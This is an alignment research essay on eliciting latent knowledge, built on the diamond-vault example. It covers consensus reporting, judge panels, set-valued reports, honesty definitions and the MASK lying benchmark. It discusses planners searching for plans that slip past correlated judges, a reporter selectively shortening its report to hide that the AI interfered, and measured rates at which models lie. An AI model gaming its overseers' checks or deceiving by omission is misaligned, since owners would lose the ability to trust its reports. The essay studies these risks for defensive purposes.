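Christiano and colleagues argue that leaving contested questions unanswered may do little harm. They want AI systems to keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, so that people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. To do this, an AI has to know whether people are safe, which should be clear in a future that is going well. If it has become ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong.

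This makes ambiguity a warning. The vault's owner could accept only plans for which the reporter answers "yes" to C, that her diamond will be kept safe. She would then accept a plan to lock the door and reject one that lets a thief in. She would also reject a plan to replace the diamond's atoms, because the reporter gives no answer about C. She doesn't have to decide what makes a diamond the same, and she loses little by rejecting that plan, since there are many ways to protect a diamond without touching its atoms. But she must treat silence as a reason not to proceed. Otherwise, if one eccentric judge disagreed with the rest about a plain theft, the reporter would give no answer and she might let the theft go ahead.

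Some contested cases are harmless. In certain heart operations, surgeons cool a patient until her brain shows no electrical activity, stop her circulation and later revive her. Idealized judges might disagree about whether she is alive in between. A planner that avoided every moment the judges might disagree about would reject an operation that could save her life. It would be better to ask whether she will be alive a week later, since all the judges would say yes. A planner that asked this would still reject a plan to destroy her body and build a copy, because the judges would disagree about whether the copy was her.

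The warning is also useless when every option is ambiguous. If the atoms are already gone when the owner starts asking, the reporter will be silent about C whatever she does next. She will have to compare plans by asking other questions, such as whether a diamond will still be on the pedestal. And if her insurance depends on A, this reporting policy won't help her with the claim.

Missed alarms are a more serious problem, and they can occur when people have no concept for what is happening. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in Bob's neurons that influence what he says. When Alice asks him for a random number, he says "7". Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no more detailed account of such a choice. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and the machines make him say "Paris", it would be plainly wrong to say that he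 answered from what he learned at school.

In the random number case, the judges may agree on every question Alice knows how to ask. She would then find no ambiguity, even if the machines were slowly changing what Bob values. Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation can't distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. To protect against subtle manipulation, they suggest averaging over versions of a person, which brings back the problems of choosing whom to count. So ambiguity about whether people are safe is some evidence of trouble, but a lack of ambiguity is much weaker evidence that they are safe.

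### Searching for plans that pass

A planner puts the panel under more pressure than an owner with a few questions, because it may consider thousands of plans and choose one that the judges accept. Suppose there is a fact about which plans are bad, and each of three judges independently accepts 10% of the bad ones. A bad plan passes a majority vote with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

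and passes unanimously with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Of 1,000 bad plans, about 28 pass a majority vote and 1 passes unanimity.

Unanimity also rejects more good plans. If each of the three judges independently accepts 90% of good plans, 972 out of 1,000 pass a majority vote and 729 pass unanimity. This loss matters little to a planner that needs only one good plan. But under either rule, a long enough search is likely to produce a bad plan that passes. Among 5,000 bad plans, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one passes unanimity.

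The advantage of unanimity shrinks if the judges make the same mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for the probability that all M members of a panel agree on one wrong answer. For a yes-or-no question, where there is only one way to be wrong, it reduces to

∏ ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1.

Here a is the members' average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. The underlying model assumes some questions are harder than others for everyone. With three judges who each accept 10% of bad plans, the model gives these results.

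| Correlation between judges' errors | Bad plans that pass a majority, per 1,000 | Bad plans that pass unanimity, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 39 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

If the correlation is 1, the three judges are no better than one. Liu measured how often panels of independently trained language models all gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of 60 problems from a mathematics competition, but on 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

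Grading proofs is closer to checking plans. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports a test in which three inexpensive language models graded 1,000 proofs, 659 of which human experts had failed. The reported rates imply that a majority of the models passed about 107 of the failed proofs, and all three passed about 45. If the models' mistakes had been independent, all three would have passed only about 3 of them. Requiring all three models to agree, rather than a majority, still cut the number of accepted bad proofs by more than half, but it also lowered the share of good proofs accepted from 91% to 78%.

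These calculations all assume that a plan can be bad regardless of what the judges think. On the constitutive reading, idealized judges have no errors to share when they disagree about a plan. There is still reason to require unanimity, since a planner that needs only two of the three votes can look for plans that split the panel. Requiring all three keeps the planner within the uses of "safe" that every judge accepts.

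Another approach is to use agreement when generating plans, instead of searching for plans that pass. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) give an algorithm for this in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It uses k models, at least s of which are safe, though nobody knows which.

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have produced that output.
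3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is rejected, try again, and abstain after R failed attempts.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If only one model could have produced a plan, the other two give it probability zero, so the algorithm never accepts it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, however "unsafe" is defined, the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If those models produce an unsafe plan once in a million attempts and R is 10, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000.

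This method, again, sometimes gives no answer. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, all ten attempts fail about 3% of the time, but if the chance is 1%, they all fail about 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little in their outputs. Their method also can't produce safe outputs if all the models are unsafe.

### Knowing where to stop

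A consensus reporter has to recognise where the judges stop agreeing. There is an argument that no training method could teach it to do this from easy cases alone. The argument is about an *automated ontology identifier*, a method that takes a suitable predictor and correct labels for a set of easy cases and produces a reporter that meets two conditions.

- *Safety*: the reporter never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no", although it may make the opposite mistake.
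- *Generalisation*: the reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Because every "yes" is certain to be correct, people can add the new case to the easy set and run the method again. If they can always find a predictor suitable for another round, the process can stop only when it has covered every case, including cases so strange that nobody has decided how the word applies. Extending a word like "diamond" to such cases depends partly on what people want from diamonds. But the training labels contained only plain facts about easy cases, so it is hard to see where information about what people want could have come from. The conclusion of the argument is that such a method is probably impossible.

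This argument is informal, and it doesn't show that the repeated rounds would ever reach the strange cases. It also assumes that no round ever adds a wrong "yes". If each round had even a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that all the labels were still correct after 100 rounds would be only about 37%.

Critics object that some cases may have no correct answer. A reporter could leave contested cases unresolved, and a planner could still look for plans that get a clear "yes". The process would stop once it had covered the cases with clear answers. That would be a remarkable achievement, but it is roughly what people hope for from a solution to ELK, and the reporter would not have to decide how to extend anyone's concepts.

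The reply is that knowing where to stop also depends on people's purposes. Imagine an operation that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would look healthy, but it would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond would suit its owner just as well as the original. Moving or rotating either one would do no harm, so a reporter could not learn from geometry alone that reflection matters for "healthy" but not for "diamond".

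A more cautious reporter might not need to find the exact boundary. It could answer only the new cases whose answers follow from the training examples by logic or by fairly weak assumptions. These may include many ordinary thefts, even if people looking at the video can't tell what happened.

The idealized judges know what people want from dogs and diamonds, so the boundary set by their agreement takes human purposes into account. But a reporter trained only on easy cases has no access to their verdicts, and the consensus rule gives it no way to tell when it should be silent.

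## Reporting every admissible translation

Under the consensus rule, the reporter tells the owner only that a diamond is on the pedestal and leaves her other questions unanswered. Under the fourth rule, it gives her every answer that an admissible translation yields. It doesn't have to choose between the judges or decide whether a hidden fact makes one of them right. How much she learns still depends on how the reporter arranges the answers.

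### Separate sets and joint reports

A *set-valued report* gives all the admissible answers to a question and not just one. Let s′ be the history in the predictor's model and J the set of admissible judges. The report on a question q is then

R(q) = {Answer(q, c_j(s′)) : j in J}.

A *joint report* covers several questions and keeps each judge's answers together:

R(q₁, …, qₙ) = {(Answer(q₁, c_j(s′)), …, Answer(qₙ, c_j(s′))) : j in J}.

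In the vault, the separate sets are {yes, no} for each of A, B and C, and {yes} for D. Someone who has only these sets can combine the answers to A, B and C in eight ways.

| A: same diamond | B: no interference | C: our diamond kept safe | Logically possible | Judge who answers this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Judge 1 |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Judge 2 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | Judge 3 |
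| No | No | No | Yes | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| No | No | Yes | No | None |

The owner can cross out the bottom four rows herself, because C holds exactly when A and B do. She needs the joint report to cross out the fourth. Suppose her insurance contract defines a diamond by its atoms, so that A is false. The joint report then leaves only judge 3's row, in which nobody interfered with the vault, while the separate sets leave B open. (A larger panel that included the admissible judge who rejects all three statements would leave B open too.)

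The owner loses more information when logic doesn't connect the questions. Suppose the control system kept the old atoms and reassembled them in their original arrangement as a second stone in a storeroom. The owner asks whether her original diamond is on the pedestal and whether it is in the storeroom. Judges 1 and 2 answer "yes" and "no", and judge 3 answers "no" and "yes". She can't tell from the separate sets whether her diamond is in both places, in one of them, or gone. The joint report shows that it is in exactly one place on every translation, so she is certain to have it if she keeps both stones.

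She could have learned this without a joint report by asking whether her diamond is in one place or the other, but only if she had thought of the question. Three logically independent statements can form 256 compound statements with different meanings, and a joint report on the three determines what each judge would say about all of them.

For a yes-or-no question, a separate set contains the same information as the supervaluationist's label: {yes} means supertrue, {no} means superfalse, and {yes, no} means indeterminate. For other questions, the set contains more. When judges disagree only about how many atoms a diamond can lose and remain the same diamond, a supervaluationist reporter can't say when the original diamond ended, but a set-valued report gives the date that follows from each judge's limit.

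The owner can also use a joint report to work out the result of supervaluation or consensus, and of a majority vote if she knows how many judges are behind each row, but she can't reconstruct the joint report from those results. This is the best argument for the fourth rule, since under aggregation the designer's choice of procedure partly determines what she hears. The argument holds only if someone has already excluded the scrambled translations, because otherwise almost every set would contain every answer.

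### Labelled answers

An owner who hears "yes and no" may think the predictor doesn't know what happened. The reporter can prevent this by labelling each answer with the translation that yields it: "If sameness follows the atoms, no; if it follows continuous form, yes." Judges 1 and 3 disagree about A, but both accept this whole sentence because it only describes how the answer depends on the meaning of the words.

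A label has to fit at least one admissible translation. All the judges would accept "if 'diamond' means egg, the pedestal is empty", but only because they all agree that 'diamond' doesn't mean egg.

For C, the label needs two conditions: "Yes, if sameness follows continuous form and only an outsider can interfere; otherwise no." A label can also include the predictor's uncertainty. If there is a 2% chance that the stone is a glass copy, the reporter can say that A is 98% likely if sameness follows form, and false if sameness follows the atoms.

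These labels work because the owner knows what atoms and crystals are. When two translations differ over something people have no concept for, the reporter might only be able to say "yes on the first reading, no on the second". Familiar examples won't help it explain the difference, because all admissible translations give the same answers about them. The reporter would have to describe unfamiliar cases, which would require teaching the owner part of the predictor's ontology.

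### Asking the owner what she means

The reporter could ask the owner a question instead of listing answers: "By 'the same diamond', do you mean the same atoms or the same crystal?" This is often quicker. If the owner asks about C and chooses the atoms, the reporter can answer "no" without asking anything else. If she chooses the crystal, the reporter only needs to ask what she counts as interference.

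*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates two reasons why a question may have no single correct answer. An ambiguous question lacks the context needed to infer what the speaker meant, and a vague one uses a poorly defined concept. A clarifying question works well for ambiguity, because the speaker knows what she meant. But an owner who uses a vague phrase like "the same diamond" may have to choose a meaning on the spot, which amounts to asking a new question.

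If she hears both answers before she chooses a reading, she can pick whichever one wins her insurance claim. If she has to choose first, the reporter's question already suggests that the answer is different for the atoms than for the crystal, although that is hardly a reason not to ask. She could avoid both problems by choosing her definitions when she buys the vault, but only for the possibilities that someone has thought of by then. A planner that tests thousands of plans also can't consult her about each one.

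The reporter also can't wait for the owner to notice that her question is unclear. In the pseudocode for their training strategies, Christiano and colleagues have a person ask questions that "a human thinks can be answered unambiguously". Anyone who hasn't heard about the atoms would think "Is it the same diamond?" is such a question.

### How the list grows

The vault example involves only two choices of meaning, one about sameness and one about interference. A realistic question could involve many more, such as whether "the vault" includes its control system, or whether a diamond is "kept" if it leaves the building for an hour. Ten independent two-way choices give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 translations, and twenty give more than a million.

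Asking clarifying questions scales much better than listing every translation, since ten questions are enough to pick out one translation from 1,024. The number of different rows in a joint report also depends on what the owner asks. Three yes-or-no statements can produce at most eight rows, however many translations there are, but an owner who asks about dozens of connected statements could get hundreds of rows, too many to read.

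### Shortening the list

A reporter can shorten a report by grouping translations that agree on the question. C depends on only two of the ten choices, so the 1,024 translations fall into four cases, which one sentence can describe. 256 translations give "yes" and 768 give "no". If the reporter describes the groups exactly, the owner loses no information relevant to C. For some questions, the answer may depend on all ten choices with no simple pattern, so an exact description could be about as long as the list of translations.

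Grouping gives the reporter some control over what the owner concludes, because the reporter can describe the same two groups as "strictly speaking no, but for all practical purposes yes" or as "no, unless you count a copy as the original." Counts can mislead her too, as shares of a panel can. She may take "768 out of 1,024 translations" to mean that C is 75% likely to be false, and the reporter could raise that figure by splitting the view that sameness follows the atoms into ten versions with slightly different limits.

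Another way is to leave out any choice of meaning that doesn't change the owner's best action. Suppose she wants to sell the stone, and buyers pay the same for any diamond of that quality. Whether it is the original doesn't affect the sale, so the reporter can omit A. If only three of the ten choices matter, eight rows are enough.

This works only if the reporter knows what she is deciding and what she cares about. She may also be wondering whether to give the stone to her granddaughter as an heirloom, in which case A matters more to her than the price.

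The danger is greater here than with grouping. The reporter can pick three of the ten choices in 120 ways and fix the other seven, which have two options each, in 128 ways, so there are 15,360 possible short reports, each correct under its own assumptions. For example, the reporter might fix "interference" as something only an outsider can do, and tell the owner that her diamond was kept safe if an object stays the same as long as its form is continuous. She would not learn that, on another admissible reading, the vault's own control system interfered with it. That omission would benefit an AI that had replaced the atoms itself. Whether it would be dishonest depends on what honesty requires of a selective report.

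Some precautions take little effort. The owner, or someone she trusts, can fix the rules for shortening before anything happens in the vault. The reporter can state the seven assumptions it made and store the full list for anyone who wants to check it. Checking rows at random is a weak safeguard, though. If the report leaves out a group that makes up a tenth of the list, a sample of 20 rows misses it about 12% of the time. For a single row out of 1,024, that rises to about 98%. It is better to ask directly whether there is any admissible translation on which someone interfered with the vault.

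### Conformal prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* is a well-developed statistical method for producing sets of answers, but its sets mean something different from sets of admissible translations. The method starts with calibration examples whose correct labels are known. For each example, it computes a score for how badly the correct label fits the model's prediction. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the examples, the set contains the true label with at least 90% probability.

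When a conformal set has two members, one of them is probably right, but the system can't determine which. A better model could shrink the set. When the reporter answers {yes, no} to A, each answer is right under some admissible translation, so a better model of the atoms would still leave both.

The difference shows up when labelers disagree. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) illustrates this with artificial data in which the same point could easily have come from any of three classes. When the calibration examples carry majority-voted labels, the prediction sets contain the true label much less often than they should. The paper instead calibrates on several labels per example, drawn in proportion to how likely each one is. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the original version of this method guarantees coverage of only 1 −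 2α for a chosen error rate α (90% when α is 5%), while a newer version guarantees 1 − α (95%).

Even the improved guarantee applies to only one label at a time. If 96% of judges said "yes" to a question and 4% said "no", the set {yes} would contain a randomly chosen judge's answer 96% of the time. The set would meet a 95% target even though it omits "no", which is also an admissible answer.

Labelled probabilities also differ from *imprecise probabilities*, which represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions when the evidence doesn't justify choosing one. The predictor has a single probability distribution, but the judges translate it differently. In the case of the possible glass copy, the two labels therefore give A probabilities of 98% and 0%. More evidence would normally narrow a range of imprecise probabilities, but a test that ruled out glass would move these numbers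 further apart, to 100% and 0%. An owner who treated them as the ends of a range and settled on about 50% would be wrong on both translations.

### Forced choices and response sets

Research on language models that grade other models' output provides some evidence about what people lose by recording a single answer when several are reasonable. Developers usually check such a grader by comparing its ratings with human ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of collecting the ratings. In a *forced choice*, the rater picks one option. In a *response set*, the rater marks every option she considers reasonable.

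Forced choices can hide what raters think. Suppose 60 out of 100 people call a comment toxic and 40 call it harmless. Each of them may think that only one answer is reasonable, or all 100 may think both answers are reasonable and 60 happened to pick "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many patterns of response sets can produce the same forced choices.

Graders differ in how they choose when they find two options acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues measured how often a language model that had picked the negative option in a forced choice would also have accepted the positive one. For ratings of whether a summary was fluent, the figure ranged from about 10% to 53% across models. Comparing two graders' ratings therefore doesn't reliably show whether they have the same view of a summary.

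The study then tested what happens when developers choose a grader by its agreement with human forced choices, then use it to decide which outputs to block or to estimate how many outputs have some property. In one fluency comparison, a standard measure of agreement favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports that the usual methods selected graders that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

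Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed various rates at which people would have accepted a second option, within the range they had measured in the models. The best of the forced-choice measures did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed rate reached about 20% to 30%. The test also somewhat favours response sets, because it defines a good blocking decision by what the simulated sets imply. It shows that forced choices are a poor guide if response sets are what matters, but it doesn't show that people can give reliable response sets.

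A sample of 100 items with both kinds of rating was enough to correct the remaining forced choices almost as well as complete information would have. Guerdan and colleagues still recommend removing the indeterminacy where possible by telling raters how to resolve unclear cases, which is the raters' equivalent of a clarifying question. Each response set belongs to a single item, and the method doesn't connect a rater's interpretation of one item with her interpretation of the next.

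### Do language models give the range of answers?

Researchers call a reply *Overton-pluralistic* if it includes every reasonable answer to a question. The term comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how close eight language models came to this standard. They asked 1,208 people in the United States three questions each, from a set of 60 on politics, religion, work and family. The participants wrote their own views, voted on one another's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's reply represented them. An algorithm grouped people by their votes. A reply counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

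On average, the models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on a question, with DeepSeek V3 highest. All eight models' replies combined would have covered only about 69%. A reply that represented just one viewpoint would have covered about 17%.

These scores give each viewpoint equal weight, much as supervaluation does with translations. On a question about gun control, the method found six viewpoints. A reply that covered only two, one held by 61% of participants and another by 5%, would score 33%, or 66% if the score weighted viewpoints by popularity. With popularity weights, seven of the eight models did worse than hypothetical replies that gave only the most common view on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people in large groups don't all agree on whether a reply represents them.

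The ranking of models is less certain than the overall result. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 participants and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini ranked highest. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Training a model to cover several perspectives seems to help. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained this way did better than one that was only prompted to cover them, and better than an earlier system called Modular Pluralism, under every version of the test. But the absolute scores depend heavily on which second language model decides whether a reply expresses a given view. Changing that model raised one of Modular Pluralism's scores from 31.4 to 60.3.

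None of these tests can detect a missing viewpoint if nobody in the sample expressed it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Overton benchmarks and argues that each should record which people judged a perspective reasonable. It also warns that varied wording does not prove that views vary. A panel of judges cannot detect a viewpoint missing from its own sample either, since a report can be complete only relative to the translations that someone thought to include.

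### From ordinary raters to idealized judges

Unlike idealized judges, ordinary raters can disagree because some of them missed a fact or weren't paying attention. Guerdan and colleagues allow for carelessness by distinguishing the options a rater marks from those she would consistently endorse if she took care. But a careful rater might still endorse different options after learning the predictor's ontology.

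Agreement among ordinary people is an equally unreliable guide. A thousand people who watched the vault's video would all say it is the same diamond, because the stone never appears to change. The idealized judges disagree because they know about the atoms.

A reasonable answer also differs from an admissible translation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some inconclusive evidence for it or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A translation can be admissible even if nobody has ever held it, since people may never have encountered a case where it mattered.

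Studies of ordinary raters are better evidence about the form of a report. They can show whether people understand labelled answers, whether they mistake "it depends what you mean" for ignorance, and how easily the order of the answers influences them. An experimenter could also approximate idealized judges fairly well on A, because the whole story can be told in ordinary words. She could tell people what happened to the atoms, check that they understood, and ask them to mark every answer they considered reasonable, then ask again after they had read the best case for the other view. If they were still divided, that would be good evidence that A is contested. Nobody can yet run this experiment on a question that depends on concepts only the predictor has, because the participants would first have to learn those concepts.

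## When a report on a contested question is honest

Few people would call a shortened report honest if it left out every reading on which the AI had interfered with the vault, even if everything in it was correct. The usual definitions of honesty don't explain why, because they assume that a question has one answer.

### Two definitions

Friedl and colleagues define honesty and truthfulness with two causal models, one of how the environment really works and one of how the AI believes it works. A question names a variable Y, and the AI answers with one of its possible values. The answer y is *truthful* if Y really has the value y. It is *honest* if no other value is more probable in the AI's own model, given what the AI has observed:

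Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations), for every value ŷ.

They illustrate the difference with a football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time. If the linesmen wrongly report an offside and he believes them, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he thinks someone has bribed them, so he ignores their report and gets the call wrong. He is honest too, since he says what he thinks is most likely. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an AI with enough information and a good enough model gives honest answers exactly when it gives truthful ones.

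Under this definition, a question is a request for the AI's best guess. Friedl and colleagues point out that someone asking the same question could instead want to know how probable the AI thinks each value is, what value it expects on average, or whether it believes any value outright. Each of these requests would need a different definition of honesty.

### A question that fits two variables

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that this leaves out ontology mismatch, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's world model. The difficulty with the diamond is instead that two variables fit the phrase "the same diamond". F is whether the stone has kept its form continuously, and M is whether it has kept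 its matter.

If the predictor assigns a probability of 1 to the control system having replaced the atoms, it also assigns a probability of 1 to "F = yes" and 0 to "M = yes". The honest answer to statement A (it is the same diamond) is then "yes" if A refers to F and "no" if it refers to M.

A permissive repair would count an answer as honest if it is honest for at least one variable that fits the question. "Yes" and "no" would then both be honest, just as both are correct under subvaluationism. A strict repair would require an answer to be honest for every variable that fits. Neither "yes" nor "no" would then be honest, so a reporter limited to those two words could not be honest. Friedl and colleagues, however, say that honesty, unlike truthfulness, is always attainable.

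We could also ask for the AI's best guess after averaging over F and M, but that makes sense only on the evidence reading, where choosing between them is a factual question that the AI could be unsure about.

### How MASK measures honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests language models against a similar definition of honesty. It defines lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020.

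The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false. Separately, it answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times and, if the proposition is yes-or-no, two related questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as its belief. A second language model identifies which answer the tested model commits to in each reply, and a program compares the tested model's answer to the first prompt with its belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses the benchmark, lists six kinds of prompt, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and confirm a falsehood the model told earlier.

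Ren and colleagues list results for ten models, which lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to lie more often (−0.60 with honesty). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The results do show that a model can have more accurate beliefs without being more honest.

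MASK would work well for a plain theft. If a reporter answers neutral questions by saying that the diamond is gone, then tells a hopeful owner that it is safe, it has lied. But Ren and colleagues deliberately leave out widely debated propositions, and A shows why. A reporter that understands A may answer the neutral question with "it depends what you mean". MASK would record this noncommittal reply as showing no belief, just as it would for a model that knew nothing about the diamond. MASK could then not count anything the reporter said about A under pressure as a lie.

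A better test would ask the neutral questions about statements that do have one answer, such as "the stone has kept its atoms", "the stone has kept its form" and "admissible judges disagree about A". A tester could then check whether what the reporter tells the owner about A is consistent with all three replies. This still wouldn't catch a reporter that tells her only that the stone has kept its form, because that contradicts none of its beliefs and MASK doesn't measure deception by omission.

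### Telling beliefs from other representations

Consistent answers are indirect evidence of belief, since a model could give the same false answer every time. In eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a reporter reads the predictor's internal state instead, but not everything represented there is the predictor's own belief. To predict what a thief will do, the predictor may represent what the thief thinks is in the vault. To predict an insurance dispute, it may represent the owner's opinion that this is the same diamond and the insurer's opinion that it is not.

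A reporter could mistake the owner's or the insurer's opinion for the predictor's own. Training on simple cases may not correct this, because all three agree in those cases. A similar problem arises if the predictor consists of several specialised parts that reach different conclusions. A reporter might learn to read the part that was usually right in training, even if the predictor sometimes relied on another part.

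Ren and colleagues say one sign that a model really believes Paris is the capital of France is that it also sends a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. In the vault example, a belief that the atoms are new should affect the predictor's forecast of a laboratory test on the stone. The owner's opinion should affect only forecasts about what people will say and do.

By this standard, the predictor may have no belief about A. It can forecast the laboratory test from what it knows about the atoms, and the insurance dispute from what it knows about people's opinions, without a further variable for whether this is *really* the same diamond. The reporter then has to work out an answer to A from the predictor's other beliefs, which requires some view of what to believe about a claim known to be indeterminate.

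### Low credence in both answers

On a view associated with Hartry Field, someone who is certain that A is indeterminate should reject both A and "not A", which means having a credence, or degree of belief, of 0 in each. Ordinary probabilities for A and "not A" must add up to 1, but on this view credences can add up to less when a claim may be indeterminate.

Santorio and Williams show in *Indeterminacy and Triviality* that this view follows from the harmless-sounding principle that anyone certain of A should be certain that A is determinate. Their argument has four steps.

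1. Suppose you learn A and become certain of it.
2. By the principle, you are now certain of Det(A), which says that A is determinately true.
3. So Det(A) is certain given A. If one claim is certain given another, it must be at least as probable as the other.
4. Det(A) is therefore at least as probable as A. If you are sure that A is indeterminate, Det(A) has probability 0, and so does A.

Santorio and Williams find the conclusion implausible, and this is the main objection to the view. If the future is open, it may be indeterminate whether you will catch a train this afternoon. You should then be unsure whether you will catch it, but on this view you should be convinced that you won't catch it and equally convinced that you won't miss it.

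They don't settle which step is wrong. On the supervaluationist's account, the principle looks doubtful, because judge 1 is certain of A and knows that A is not determinate. They also discuss the possibility that nobody can learn an indeterminate claim on its own, which would block the argument at the start. That seems reasonable in the vault case. The predictor can learn where the atoms went, but it is hard to see how it could learn A and nothing more from an observation.

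### Divided credence

An epistemicist thinks A is either true or false, even though we don't know which, so she can divide her credence between A and "not A" as she would for any other unknown fact. Her two credences add to 1, and the laws of probability need no change.

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field objects that this blurs the difference between questions whose answers we can't discover and questions that have no factual answer. We may never be able to learn certain details of a black hole's interior, but there are still facts about them. He finds it "beyond belief" that the same is true of whether a borderline person is rich. He adds that the difference has mattered in science. Lorentz and Einstein agreed that no one could verify whether two distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify.

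A reporter that divided its credence would describe A and an unopened box in the same terms. It would also have to choose a split, and the predictor's information about the atoms gives no reason to prefer 60% to 40%.

### A separate credence for each translation

In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams (2013) proposes that a person should have one credence for each way of making the words precise. If the predictor is certain that the atoms are new, its credence in A is 1 on the translation that follows form and 0 on the one that follows matter. Its state of mind is the set {0, 1}. Williams leaves out the numbers between them because no translation supports a credence of, say, 0.5.

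Williams considers how to act on such a set. In his main example, Alpha enters a machine, Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself, and he can pay a small sum now to make Omega rich. If the machine instead had a 50% chance of destroying Alpha, he could weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, and with Williams's figures paying would have the higher expected value. But Williams rejects this averaging when the outcome is indeterminate. He holds that either choice is permissible, because paying is best if Alpha is Omega and refusing is best if he isn't. In his view, Alpha should choose at random, with the chance of paying equal to the share of precise meanings on which he is Omega.

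Williams applies the same rule to assertions. If saying something true is worth +1 and saying something false −1, a person may either affirm or deny that a borderline patch is red. A reporter that followed the rule and gave the three judges equal weight would answer "yes" to A with probability 2/3 and "no" with probability 1/3.

Choices that the rule permits at different times can together guarantee a loss. Suppose Alpha pays $100, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal and return $50. If Alpha is not Omega, he should accept, so the rule permits it. But he has then lost $50 for nothing, whether or not he is Omega. Williams's solution is that each time Alpha acts, he sets aside the precise meanings on which that action was a mistake and uses only the remaining ones for later choices. Once he has paid the $100, he will therefore refuse the refund.

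In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss objects to Williams's theory and offers alternatives. She defends the view that rationality places no basic requirements on how a person's attitudes at different times fit together. This view is hard to reconcile with a record of past choices that binds later ones.

The running record would make a reporter's later answers consistent with its first, but the first would still be arbitrary, and the owner would take it as information about her stone. Random choice makes more sense for Alpha, who has to either pay or refuse, than for a reporter, which can say that the judges disagree.

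### A case with both kinds of uncertainty

Suppose the predictor is 90% sure that the control system replaced the atoms and 10% sure that nothing happened.

| History | Probability | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Status of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms replaced | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No | Indeterminate |
| Nothing happened | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Determinately true |
| Credence in A on each judge's translation | | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | |

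The credence that A is determinately true is 0.1, that it is determinately false 0, and that it is indeterminate 0.9. The average over histories and judges is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.7.

On Field's view, the credence in A is 0.1 and the credence in "not A" is 0. An epistemicist who splits her credence in the same proportions as the panel has credence 0.7 in A and 0.3 in "not A". On Williams's view, the credence in A is the set {0.1, 1}.

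The figure of 0.7 leaves out the most. The predictor would also give 0.7 if it were 70% sure that nothing had happened and 30% sure that a thief had taken the diamond, and someone could settle that question by inspecting the stone. In the 90/10 case, an inspection that confirmed the replacement would only move the average to 2/3, where it would stay.

No judge's translation gives 0.7 either, so the figure is a poor guide to decisions. Suppose the owner can pay $50 for a contract that pays $100 if A is true. At 0.7 the contract seems worth $70. But it is worth $100 if it defines sameness by form and only $10 if by matter. If two more judges with judge 3's translation joined the panel, the average would fall to 0.46 and the contract would no longer look worth buying.

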